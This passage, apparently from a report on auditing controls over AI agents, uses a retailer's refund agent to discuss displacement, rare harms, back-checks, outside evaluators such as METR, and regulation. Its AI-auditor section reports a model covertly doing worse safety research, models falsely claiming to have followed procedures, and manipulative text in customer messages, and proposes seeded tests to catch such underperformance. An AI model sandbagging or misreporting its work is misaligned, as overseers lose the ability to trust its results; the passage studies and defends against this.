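The estimate of 8 could also be due to chance. If each figure comes from a single month with 1,000 large refunds, the estimate's 95% interval runs from about −12 to 28, so the approval step might even have made things worse. With 12 months of data on each side, the interval narrows to about 2 to 14, but that would require checking 48,000 refunds, which would take 4,000 hours at five minutes each.

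The retailer therefore needs an outcome that a computer can look up. It could use the share of refunds for returned goods that had not reached the warehouse within 30 days. This measure would miss other kinds of fraud and would include some refunds to honest customers whose parcels were lost. But the warehouse records don't depend on the agent or the reviewers, and lost parcels should affect both groups of regions about equally.

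### When the problem moves

The most obvious way around a $500 limit is to stay below it, so the auditor counts refunds between $450 and $500, which don't need approval.

| Refunds of $450 to $500 per month | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that introduced the approval step | 800 | 880 | 80 |
| Other regions | 790 | 810 | 20 |

The same subtraction as before gives 60 extra refunds a month just under the limit. This is *displacement*, in which a control reduces a problem in one place and increases it in another, the same kind of side effect as Wijen's waterbed.

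The 60 extra refunds may be legitimate. The agent may have started offering customers $490 immediately instead of asking them to wait for a reviewer, and many may have accepted, so the auditor should examine each one. If the regions with the approval step pay about 1,000 large refunds a month, the step prevents about eight improper ones. If six of the 60 extra refunds are improper, the net gain is two a month, and it is smaller if the amounts are similar and the retailer counts the reviewer's salary.

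The rate of improper refunds above $500 would still look good, and could even reach zero if every dishonest customer learned to ask for $480. The main outcome should therefore be total losses from improper refunds of any size, issued through any tool.

The auditor can also add up payments by order number. An order with two refunds of $450 suggests splitting, and an increase in such orders after the rule began is stronger evidence than a single case. The same check should cover gift cards and bulk credits. If the agent splits payments in a replay when no customer has asked for it, the problem is in the agent. If splitting happens only in live conversations, customers or staff may be asking for it.

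Controls can also harm honest customers. A reviewer who refuses every doubtful claim will reduce fraud but leave some customers with a broken refrigerator and no refund. The auditor should count the valid claims that the retailer refused or delayed, even though these mistakes cost the company nothing in the short run.

### Rare and severe harms

Counting outcomes works for refunds because the retailer pays many of them, but it is nearly useless for a rare event such as the agent deleting the customer database.

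Suppose the chance of a deletion in any year is 1% without a control and 0.5% with it. The control halves the risk, which could be worth a lot of money. But a year without a deletion is 99% likely if the control is useless and 99.5% likely if it works. An auditor who initially thought the control was 50% likely to work should raise that estimate to only 50.1% after a year without a deletion.

Data from many companies helps only a little. If 100 similar companies with the same control all went a year without incidents, the auditor's belief that the control works should rise from 50% to about 62%, assuming the companies' risks are independent. The risks may not be independent if the companies all rent the same agent. Angst and colleagues could study breaches because they had data on thousands of hospitals over nine years. A single hospital with average risk would have had a breach about once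 in 48 years.

A common substitute is to count smaller events that might lead to the severe one. For the database, the auditor could count how often the agent tried to delete records and the software refused, or how many accounts have permission to delete them. Fewer refused attempts might mean that the agent has become safer, or that it has found a route the software doesn't block, so the auditor needs to know which routes the count includes.

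Small accidents can also have different causes from large ones. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge the safety of its refining processes. Injury rates mostly reflect events such as falls and cuts, which are poor predictors of whether a tower will overflow with flammable liquid. Similarly, the retailer could learn almost nothing about the risk to its database from a drop in improper refunds.

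For this kind of harm, the auditor has to rely on evidence about the control itself. The auditor traces every account that could delete the database, tries the deletion on a copy, and times how long the staff take to restore the data from a backup. These tests don't give the probability of a disaster, but they can reveal problems for the retailer to fix that day, such as a deletion that nothing blocked or a backup that is eight months old.

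## Keeping the audit itself from becoming a ceremony

An audit is also a control, and a company can adopt one for show. An auditor who discovers that the retailer's only backup is eight months old has to say so in the report. But if the head of customer service hired the auditor and will also choose next year's, the auditor may be tempted to call the backup "an opportunity for improvement" and mention it only late in the report.

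### Power's argument and the reply to it

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this argument in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. By then, Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to much of public life, including hospitals and universities. Power argued that as auditing spread, auditors looked less at what an organization did and more at its system for controlling what it did. He called this the "control of control". At the retailer, an auditor working this way would confirm that the approval rule has an owner, a review date and a log, but might never examine a refund.

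Power described two ways audits go wrong. An organization may separate the audit from the work, with a compliance office producing documents for the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may take over the work, so people do whatever is easiest to audit. A refund reviewer who has to write a paragraph justifying each decision has less time to look at the orders. Power also noticed that when an audit fails, people rarely doubt auditing and usually ask for more of it.

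The main reply is that checking every case is impractical. The retailer's agent issues 1.2 million refunds a year, and spending five minutes checking each would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people. Testing the approval check in the payment software takes a few days and covers every refund that passes through it. Financial auditors came to rely on companies' internal controls for much the same reason, as companies grew too large for anyone to check each transaction.

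The reply is right about the cost, but checking the system is a good substitute for checking conduct only if somebody also checks enough conduct to know that the system works. The 60 seeded requests took the retailer's reviewers about five hours and showed that they missed most improper refunds. The auditor could not have learned this from the approval procedure.

Power illustrates his book's argument with examples, but he did not measure how often audits are empty. The best evidence on that comes from factories in India.

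### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

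Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. The industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but it lost.

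The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot.
2. **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool.
3. **Back-checks:** a *back-check* is an independent repeat of a sample of an auditor's measurements. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the audited plants and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
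4. **A bonus for accuracy, from the second year:** the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows what they found there for suspended particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust.

| Readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
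|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

The back-checks did not show the same cluster of readings just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been meeting the limit as cheaply as possible. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number slightly below the limit than to take a measurement, even when an accurate reading would have pleased the client.

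Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, and for soot and dust, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system than at those they audited under the old one. The old system's inaccuracy therefore can't have come only from a few dishonest firms.

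About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

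The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The researchers saw no good reason to cap them, because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't settle this, because the plants got the parts as a package. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomized. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check on one of their clients.

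Duflo and colleagues also explain why the parts probably need one another. Auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants would still look for a lenient auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A company that adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence that its audits are honest. The experiment also lasted only two years, so the back-checkers had little time to become friendly with the auditors.

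Auditing an agent takes more judgment than measuring pollution. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a refund was proper, and no instrument can settle the question. But in both kinds of audit, an auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please the client, and vaguer standards make that easier to do.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The retailer's board should choose the auditor, rather than the head of customer service, whose bonus depends on fast refunds. The closest match to the Gujarat arrangement would be for the retailer's insurer to charge every company it insures a levy and assign each one an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, at a fixed fee.

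The audit fee has to cover the work. Sixty seeded requests at 20 minutes each take the auditor about 20 hours, so a firm that bids for ten hours in total isn't planning to run them all. This calculation would also have helped the customers of Delve's auditors.

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent audits for the companies that build the most capable models. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work at organizations that might carry them out. The paper argues that an auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work or continued access. It recommends public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Before the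 field grows much further, the paper adds, it should develop ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. There isn't much time, because Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

An outside evaluator can still depend on AI companies even if they don't pay it. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside study of an AI company so far, estimating how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to do the study. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

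*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, mainly because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself discloses the social ties. Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators without shares can still have something to lose.

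In May 2026, METR published a review finding that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that autumn. It is reassuring that METR could criticize Anthropic and be invited back, but this doesn't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a major product launch.

### What the auditor gets to see

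Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on matters such as test scores, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

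This access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that it was plausible the overall speedup did exceed a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

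Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, or long-running concealment |
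| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Completely new methods of evasion |

They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered level 1 the peak of current practice, and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level 1 audit can't reliably tell a real control from one that exists only on paper, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. METR's November study seems closer to level 2 in the access it had, but it mainly examined the pace of research, not whether Anthropic's controls on its agents worked.

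The levels describe audits of companies that build AI models, but a retailer can apply the same idea to a refund agent for much less money. If the auditor only reads policies and interviews managers, the auditor should state in the report that nobody checked the policies or the managers' answers against the ledger. If the vendor has no good reason for refusing to share its logs, the auditor should count the refusal against the vendor, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and never record the control as passed.

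The report should also name the model, tools and settings that the auditor tested, and it should expire when any of them changes in a way that matters. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically in this way.

### Who sees the findings

METR published its conclusions about Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Under the terms described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed this evidence with the stated aim of protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

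METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, unlike most readers of audit reports.

Some of METR's earlier terms were worse. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review from October, disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything.

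Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of how it speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for making more of the evidence public. She says that talk of "auditing" the risk that an AI system might escape human control is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring it, and that outsiders need the evidence to develop standards. METR's caveat that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations supports her, since a second reader is most useful when evidence is ambiguous.

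Most agent controls are easier to judge. Accountants know how to check whether a person approved a payment, so the retailer's customers can reasonably rely on a summary. Publishing the details could help a fraudster, who might learn that reviewers catch only 17% of improper requests on nights and weekends. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or a redacted version while the board, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. The retailer's insurer should get the full report too. The auditor should write the public summary, and if the retailer removes anything from it, the summary should say how many findings are missing and how serious they are.

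### Who repeats a sample

Back-checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Suppose the auditor reads 300 approved refunds and reports that six were improper. A second team, which the auditor didn't choose, rereads a random 60 of them without seeing the auditor's answers and finds five improper refunds. That implies about 25 in the full 300, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 54, so even the low end is nearly twice what the auditor reported.

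The second team can't tell from this whether the auditor was lenient or careless. Carelessness also favors the client, because an auditor who skims the orders will miss bad refunds more often than invent them. Either way, the insurer has good reason to hire someone else.

A small sample is enough to make cheating risky. If the auditor invents k results and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that the second team repeats at least one of them is:

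**1 − 0.8^k**

An auditor who invents ten results has an 89% chance of being caught. An auditor who invents only one will probably go undetected, but gains very little.

Two teams reading the same refund records should usually agree, because the records don't change from day to day as pollution does. Tests that run the agent are harder to repeat, because the second team needs the same version of the model.

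An insurer or regulator with many reports can also check whether too many results fall just above the pass mark. Suppose 100 companies each run 60 seeded tests, and the pass mark is 80%. Even if every company's reviewers had a true catch rate of 82%, chance would spread the results out, and only about half the companies would score between 80% and 85%. If 73 of the 100 reports fall in that range, something has gone wrong. The auditors may have adjusted the figures, or companies that failed may have withheld their reports, which would raise the expected share from 50% to about 69%. The insurer can tell these two explanations apart by counting how many companies started an audit and never filed the result.

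Somebody also has to oversee the auditors. For certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, part of that oversight comes from ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It builds on an older general standard that requires certifiers to manage conflicts of interest and bars them from certifying a management system they recently helped to set up.

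These rules are sensible, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier. They also add another layer to Power's control of control, since an accreditation body checks the procedures of a certifier that checks the procedures of a company. Accreditation bodies watch some audits in progress, but that is weaker than a back-check because an auditor who knows someone is watching will probably be careful that day.

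Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be much more useful if it repeated some of the auditors' tests itself. No outsider can currently repeat the tests in METR's November study, because the data are inside Anthropic.

### Using AI as the auditor

AI weakens the argument that checking conduct costs too much. A model could read all 1.2 million of the retailer's refunds instead of a few hundred. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to analyze or summarize information that a company considers too sensitive to show human auditors directly. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used its free allowance of Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis, so the audited company's product apparently helped with the audit.

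An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the agent it audits. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 12,000 refunds in a year, and an auditor built on an unrelated model misses 10% of them, or 1,200. An auditor built on the agent's own model might accept the same false stories the agent did. If it missed 80%, 9,600 wrongful refunds would go unnoticed, and it would still be true to report that the auditor had read every one. The retailer should therefore use a model from a different developer for the audit, and the vendor should not choose it. Different models can still share some weaknesses, because developers train them on similar data. A customer's message may also contain text intended to manipulate whichever model reads it.

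The auditor also can't assume that a model used in the audit is doing its best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The finding was about research rather than audits, but both involve looking for faults in AI systems. Covert poor work would be especially hard to notice in an audit, because a poor audit may find few problems, as would a good audit of controls that work.

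Seeded tests can help here too. The retailer could prepare two matched sets of records, each with 60 known improper refunds, and describe the task as ordinary bookkeeping for one set and as an audit of an AI agent for the other. If the model finds 52 in the first set and 41 in the second, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That would be good reason not to rely on the model for audits, even without knowing the cause. A good result would be weaker evidence, since the model may have recognized the test.

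The retailer should also keep a log of which files the AI auditor opened, because the models in Shin's experiments often claimed to have followed a procedure they had skipped. A person should review a random sample of the refunds the AI auditor passed, because otherwise no person would check them.

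## What regulators can require and reward

The retailer has no duty to commission an audit, and a company that expects bad results may prefer not to. Regulators can require an audit, and they can reward good controls, for instance by reducing a company's fine when something goes wrong. But if any company with an approval policy qualifies for the reward, the law will produce ceremonial adoption, with companies writing policies whether or not anyone follows them. Research suggests that this has already happened under US discrimination law.

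### How employers came to define compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but doesn't list what an employer has to do to comply. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at Berkeley, argued that employers defined compliance themselves and that courts then accepted their definition. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

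*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's 2018 review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes how courts came to give legal weight to companies' own grievance procedures. Executives knew little about the law, so personnel managers and diversity consultants told them what their companies needed, often exaggerating the legal risk. Companies adopted grievance procedures, training and annual performance ratings. When employees sued, the companies' lawyers presented these structures as proof of good intentions. Judges at first mentioned grievance procedures only occasionally, then began to treat them as relevant. In 1998, the Supreme Court accepted them as a defense in some harassment cases.

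None of this required anyone to check whether the procedures reduced discrimination. Dobbin concludes that such measures survive because they succeed in court, whether or not they do any good in the workplace.

A law requiring "appropriate human oversight" of AI agents would similarly leave companies to decide what that means. Most might choose an approval queue, because a queue is easy to describe and their competitors have one. Ten years later, a judge might treat any queue as oversight, including one where the reviewer spends eight seconds on each refund.

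### Judges who accepted a policy as proof

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested whether judges do this. They took a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how judges treated structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They counted a judge as *deferring* to a structure when the judge used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it was adequate. They did not count cases where the judge analyzed adequacy even minimally, so their figures probably understate deference.

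Judges deferred more often over time. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives the rates for the same sample. District court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. Appeals court judges deferred in no opinions before 1980, but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the flaw in the reporting rule but still ruled for the company, saying that "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do."

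Other judges have checked whether a company followed its own policy, as a good auditor would. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and had never mentioned it to her until she complained. The promotion would not have broken the rule as written. The judge needed only the policy and some records of how the company had used it.

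Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning at least part of the case. Employees won something in 43% of the opinions, and one instance of deference would reduce that chance to about 20%. Deference was almost as damaging to employees as a judge examining the structure and finding it adequate. The effect of deference was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees more.

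A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention its policies afterwards to justify the decision, in which case deference didn't cause the result. Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out, because they had only the written opinions. When they repeated the analysis on 450 opinions in which the law prohibited judges from drawing inferences in the employer's favor, the association was just as strong. They think many judges draw the inference without noticing. The study also didn't measure whether each structure worked, so some procedures that judges accepted without scrutiny may have been good.

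Judges were most likely to defer when the employee lacked clout, or when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. Human oversight of an agent may be just as hard to observe, since the court would have to know what the reviewer looked at before pressing "approve". A customer disputing a refund also has little clout against a national retailer.

### The argument over giving credit

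Courts are not the only ones who reward compliance structures. In 2003, Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, pointed out that many areas of US law, from environmental to securities law, reduce or remove a company's liability if it can demonstrate an "effective" compliance program. She saw two problems with this:

- Companies can easily imitate the signs of an effective program, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works, particularly after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy protection without changing its behavior.
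- Companies that do want to obey the law have to buy the same structures, because not having them is so risky. The money may achieve nothing.

Krawiec thought most managers were sincerely committed to preventing violations, but she objected that the evidence for compliance programs was too weak to justify such large legal benefits.

Most legal scholars who had written about compliance programs favored giving credit, with good reason. A company that searches for its own violations creates records that others can use against it, so an honest company may be better off not looking unless the law reduces its penalties.

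Suppose a company commits ten violations a year, and the regulator finds two of them and fines the company $100,000 for each. The company pays $200,000. If it starts monitoring itself, violations fall to six, but it finds and reports five of them and pays $500,000. Monitoring has prevented four violations but cost the company an extra $300,000 in fines. A 75% discount would reduce those fines to $125,000, making monitoring worthwhile if it costs less than $75,000.

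The result depends on how the company earns the discount. If a written program is enough, the company can write one, monitor nothing, commit all ten violations and pay $50,000 for the two that the regulator finds. This is cheaper than honest monitoring, as Krawiec feared. If the discount applies only to violations that the company finds and reports itself, a company that doesn't look still pays $200,000.

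The numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides disagree less than it seems. Giving companies credit can encourage real monitoring if the credit depends on something they can't produce without monitoring.

### The Justice Department's three questions

Federal prosecutors have to make this distinction when they decide whether to charge a company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to impose an outside monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions:

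1. Is the program well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to work?
3. Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors must find out whether the company has only a "paper program". The first and third questions roughly match design and operating effectiveness. The second is a useful addition because it can reveal a problem before any control fails. For example, the retailer's approval rule may be well designed, but one reviewer can't examine 300 large refunds a day.

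Many of the suggested follow-up questions require evidence that is hard to produce without a working program. Prosecutors can ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, whether the company has refused their requests for resources, and whether it tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish. They can also compare the technology the company uses to find customers with what it uses to find misconduct. The retailer would struggle to justify having 40 engineers working on its sales agent and nobody who can search the refund log.

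The September 2024 update added questions about artificial intelligence. Prosecutors can ask what controls ensure that a company uses AI only for its intended purposes, whether the company tests that it works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. A stop drill would help answer the last question. Prosecutors can also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess AI. For the retailer, that could be the rate of improper refunds when clerks made the decisions, if the retailer recorded it. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026), a law firm's guide from March 2026, still relied on the September 2024 text.

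One violation does not prove that a compliance program was ineffective. The U.S. Department of Justice treats a program's discovery of misconduct as a strong sign that it was working, particularly if the company could then fix the problem and report it. This is sensible, because a standard of zero violations would reward companies that don't look for misconduct.

The guidance is of limited use for preventing harm. Prosecutors use it during a criminal investigation, so most companies will never have to answer its questions. It is "neither a checklist nor a formula", which leaves room for judgment but also allows a busy prosecutor to accept extensive paperwork as evidence that controls work. Prosecutors can ask whether a company tests its controls, but the guidance doesn't require them to repeat a test.

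### New York City's hiring-tool law

Under disclosure rules, a regulator makes companies publish evidence and relies on customers, journalists or employees to react to it. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

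The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. These figures measure outcomes, which makes them much better evidence than a statement of principles. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the pressure to improve is supposed to come from publishing the results.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found published audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

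The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool or believe that its recruiters make the real decisions. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

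The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which is unknown. If 10% did, the 18 published audits would mean that almost half of the covered employers complied, but if 80% did, the rate would be about 6%. An employer whose audit shows a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones.

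In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and about three quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

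The auditors had in effect run a back-check and a seeded test on the regulator, and they learned more from both than they could have from the number of complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them, so two complaints in two years is weak evidence that employers were complying.

A small change would make the law much easier to enforce. The law could require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a reason. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach, and the city could check a random sample of the statements. Some employers would still give false or doubtful reasons, but the city could investigate a false statement more easily than it can investigate an employer that has filed nothing.

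### When evidence depends on the vendor

Another problem for the retailer, and often for New York's employers, is that someone else built the system. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a vendor might meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm.

In the model, a vendor makes two choices. It decides how auditable to make its product, for instance through documentation and standardized tests, and how much to spend on reducing harm, which the model calls mitigation. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. Regulators can penalize the vendor only if someone produces evidence. In simplified form:

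**chance of harm = initial risk − mitigation**

**vendor's expected penalty = size of penalty × chance of harm × exposure to enforcement**

Exposure rises with the product's auditability, the customer's monitoring and any independent audits. The vendor has to reach a minimum level of auditability to sell the product, but more would cost money and help regulators find problems, so it stops at the minimum. If switching vendors is expensive, the customer monitors less because it can do little with the evidence. With less monitoring, the vendor has less reason to spend on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*.

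In one example, the chance of harm is 60% without any mitigation, and removing the risk completely is best for society.

| Situation | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0% |

In this example, customers' freedom to leave reduces the chance of harm, but audits reduce it more. When other values are tried in the same equations, the chance of harm is still 21% if customers can switch without difficulty but there are no independent audits. Audits less than half as strong as those in the last row would reduce it to zero, even if switching remained hard.

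In the model, documentation reduces the chance of harm when it helps reveal violations. If regulators doubled the minimum level of auditability in the first row, the chance of harm would fall from 37% to about 25%, because the model assumes that more auditability produces more evidence of violations. If the required documents revealed nothing about violations, the chance of harm would be about 51% no matter how many the vendor supplied. A regulator should therefore ask whether a document would make a violation easier to find. A list of every tool the refund agent can use would do so, unlike a page about the vendor's commitment to fairness.

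Burnat and Davidson consider two other remedies. Incident reports give regulators evidence that doesn't come through the vendor. Liability for outcomes makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, whether or not anyone can prove what it did wrong. The retailer's contract could similarly make the vendor cover half of all improper refunds. But someone would still have to notice them, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before paying for a deleted customer database.

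The numbers in the example are illustrative and don't come from real vendors. The model also assumes that everyone knows the initial risk and that independent audits really are independent. In Gujarat, making them independent took changes to who chose, paid and checked the auditors. The model still shows that a well-run vendor maximizing its profits would choose proxy compliance, without anyone being careless or irrational.

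### Could more rules weaken control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and proposes that more regulation may leave organizations with less control over their AI systems. He distinguishes governance formalization, such as committees and policies, from governance control, which is the ability to change or stop what a system does. He thinks regulation can increase the first while reducing the second in four ways:

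- **Fragmented authority:** legal, compliance, ethics and technology departments each get part of the decision, and nobody has all of it.
- **Symbolic structures:** companies create committees that can advise but can't veto.
- **Control moves outside:** the company stays responsible for a system that a vendor runs and updates.
- **Paralysis:** people with overlapping responsibilities hesitate to act.

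Before the retailer adopted three new policies, a customer-service manager who noticed the agent paying suspicious refunds at 2 a.m. might have switched it off. Now she may have to wait for the risk committee to approve the shutdown at its Thursday meeting.

This is a conjecture. Frimpong does not test his propositions, calls them exploratory, and does not claim that the inversion happens everywhere. Some evidence points the other way. Australian businesses that had faced enforcement had implemented more of their compliance systems, and Short and Toffel found better compliance at facilities under heavy inspection, though not at those that committed under a direct threat. Spreading authority can also be deliberate and useful, as when a rule requires two engineers to agree before anyone raises the $500 limit.

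A regulator could test Frimpong's idea with stop drills. It could time how long companies take to halt an agent before and after a new rule takes effect, and compare them with similar companies that the rule doesn't cover. If the average rose from 10 minutes to 50 among the regulated companies and stayed the same elsewhere, Frimpong's case would be much stronger.

Rule-makers may instead silently expect only ceremonial adoption. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) argues that this is common and can even help organizations, because some fashionable practices do damage when people take them seriously.

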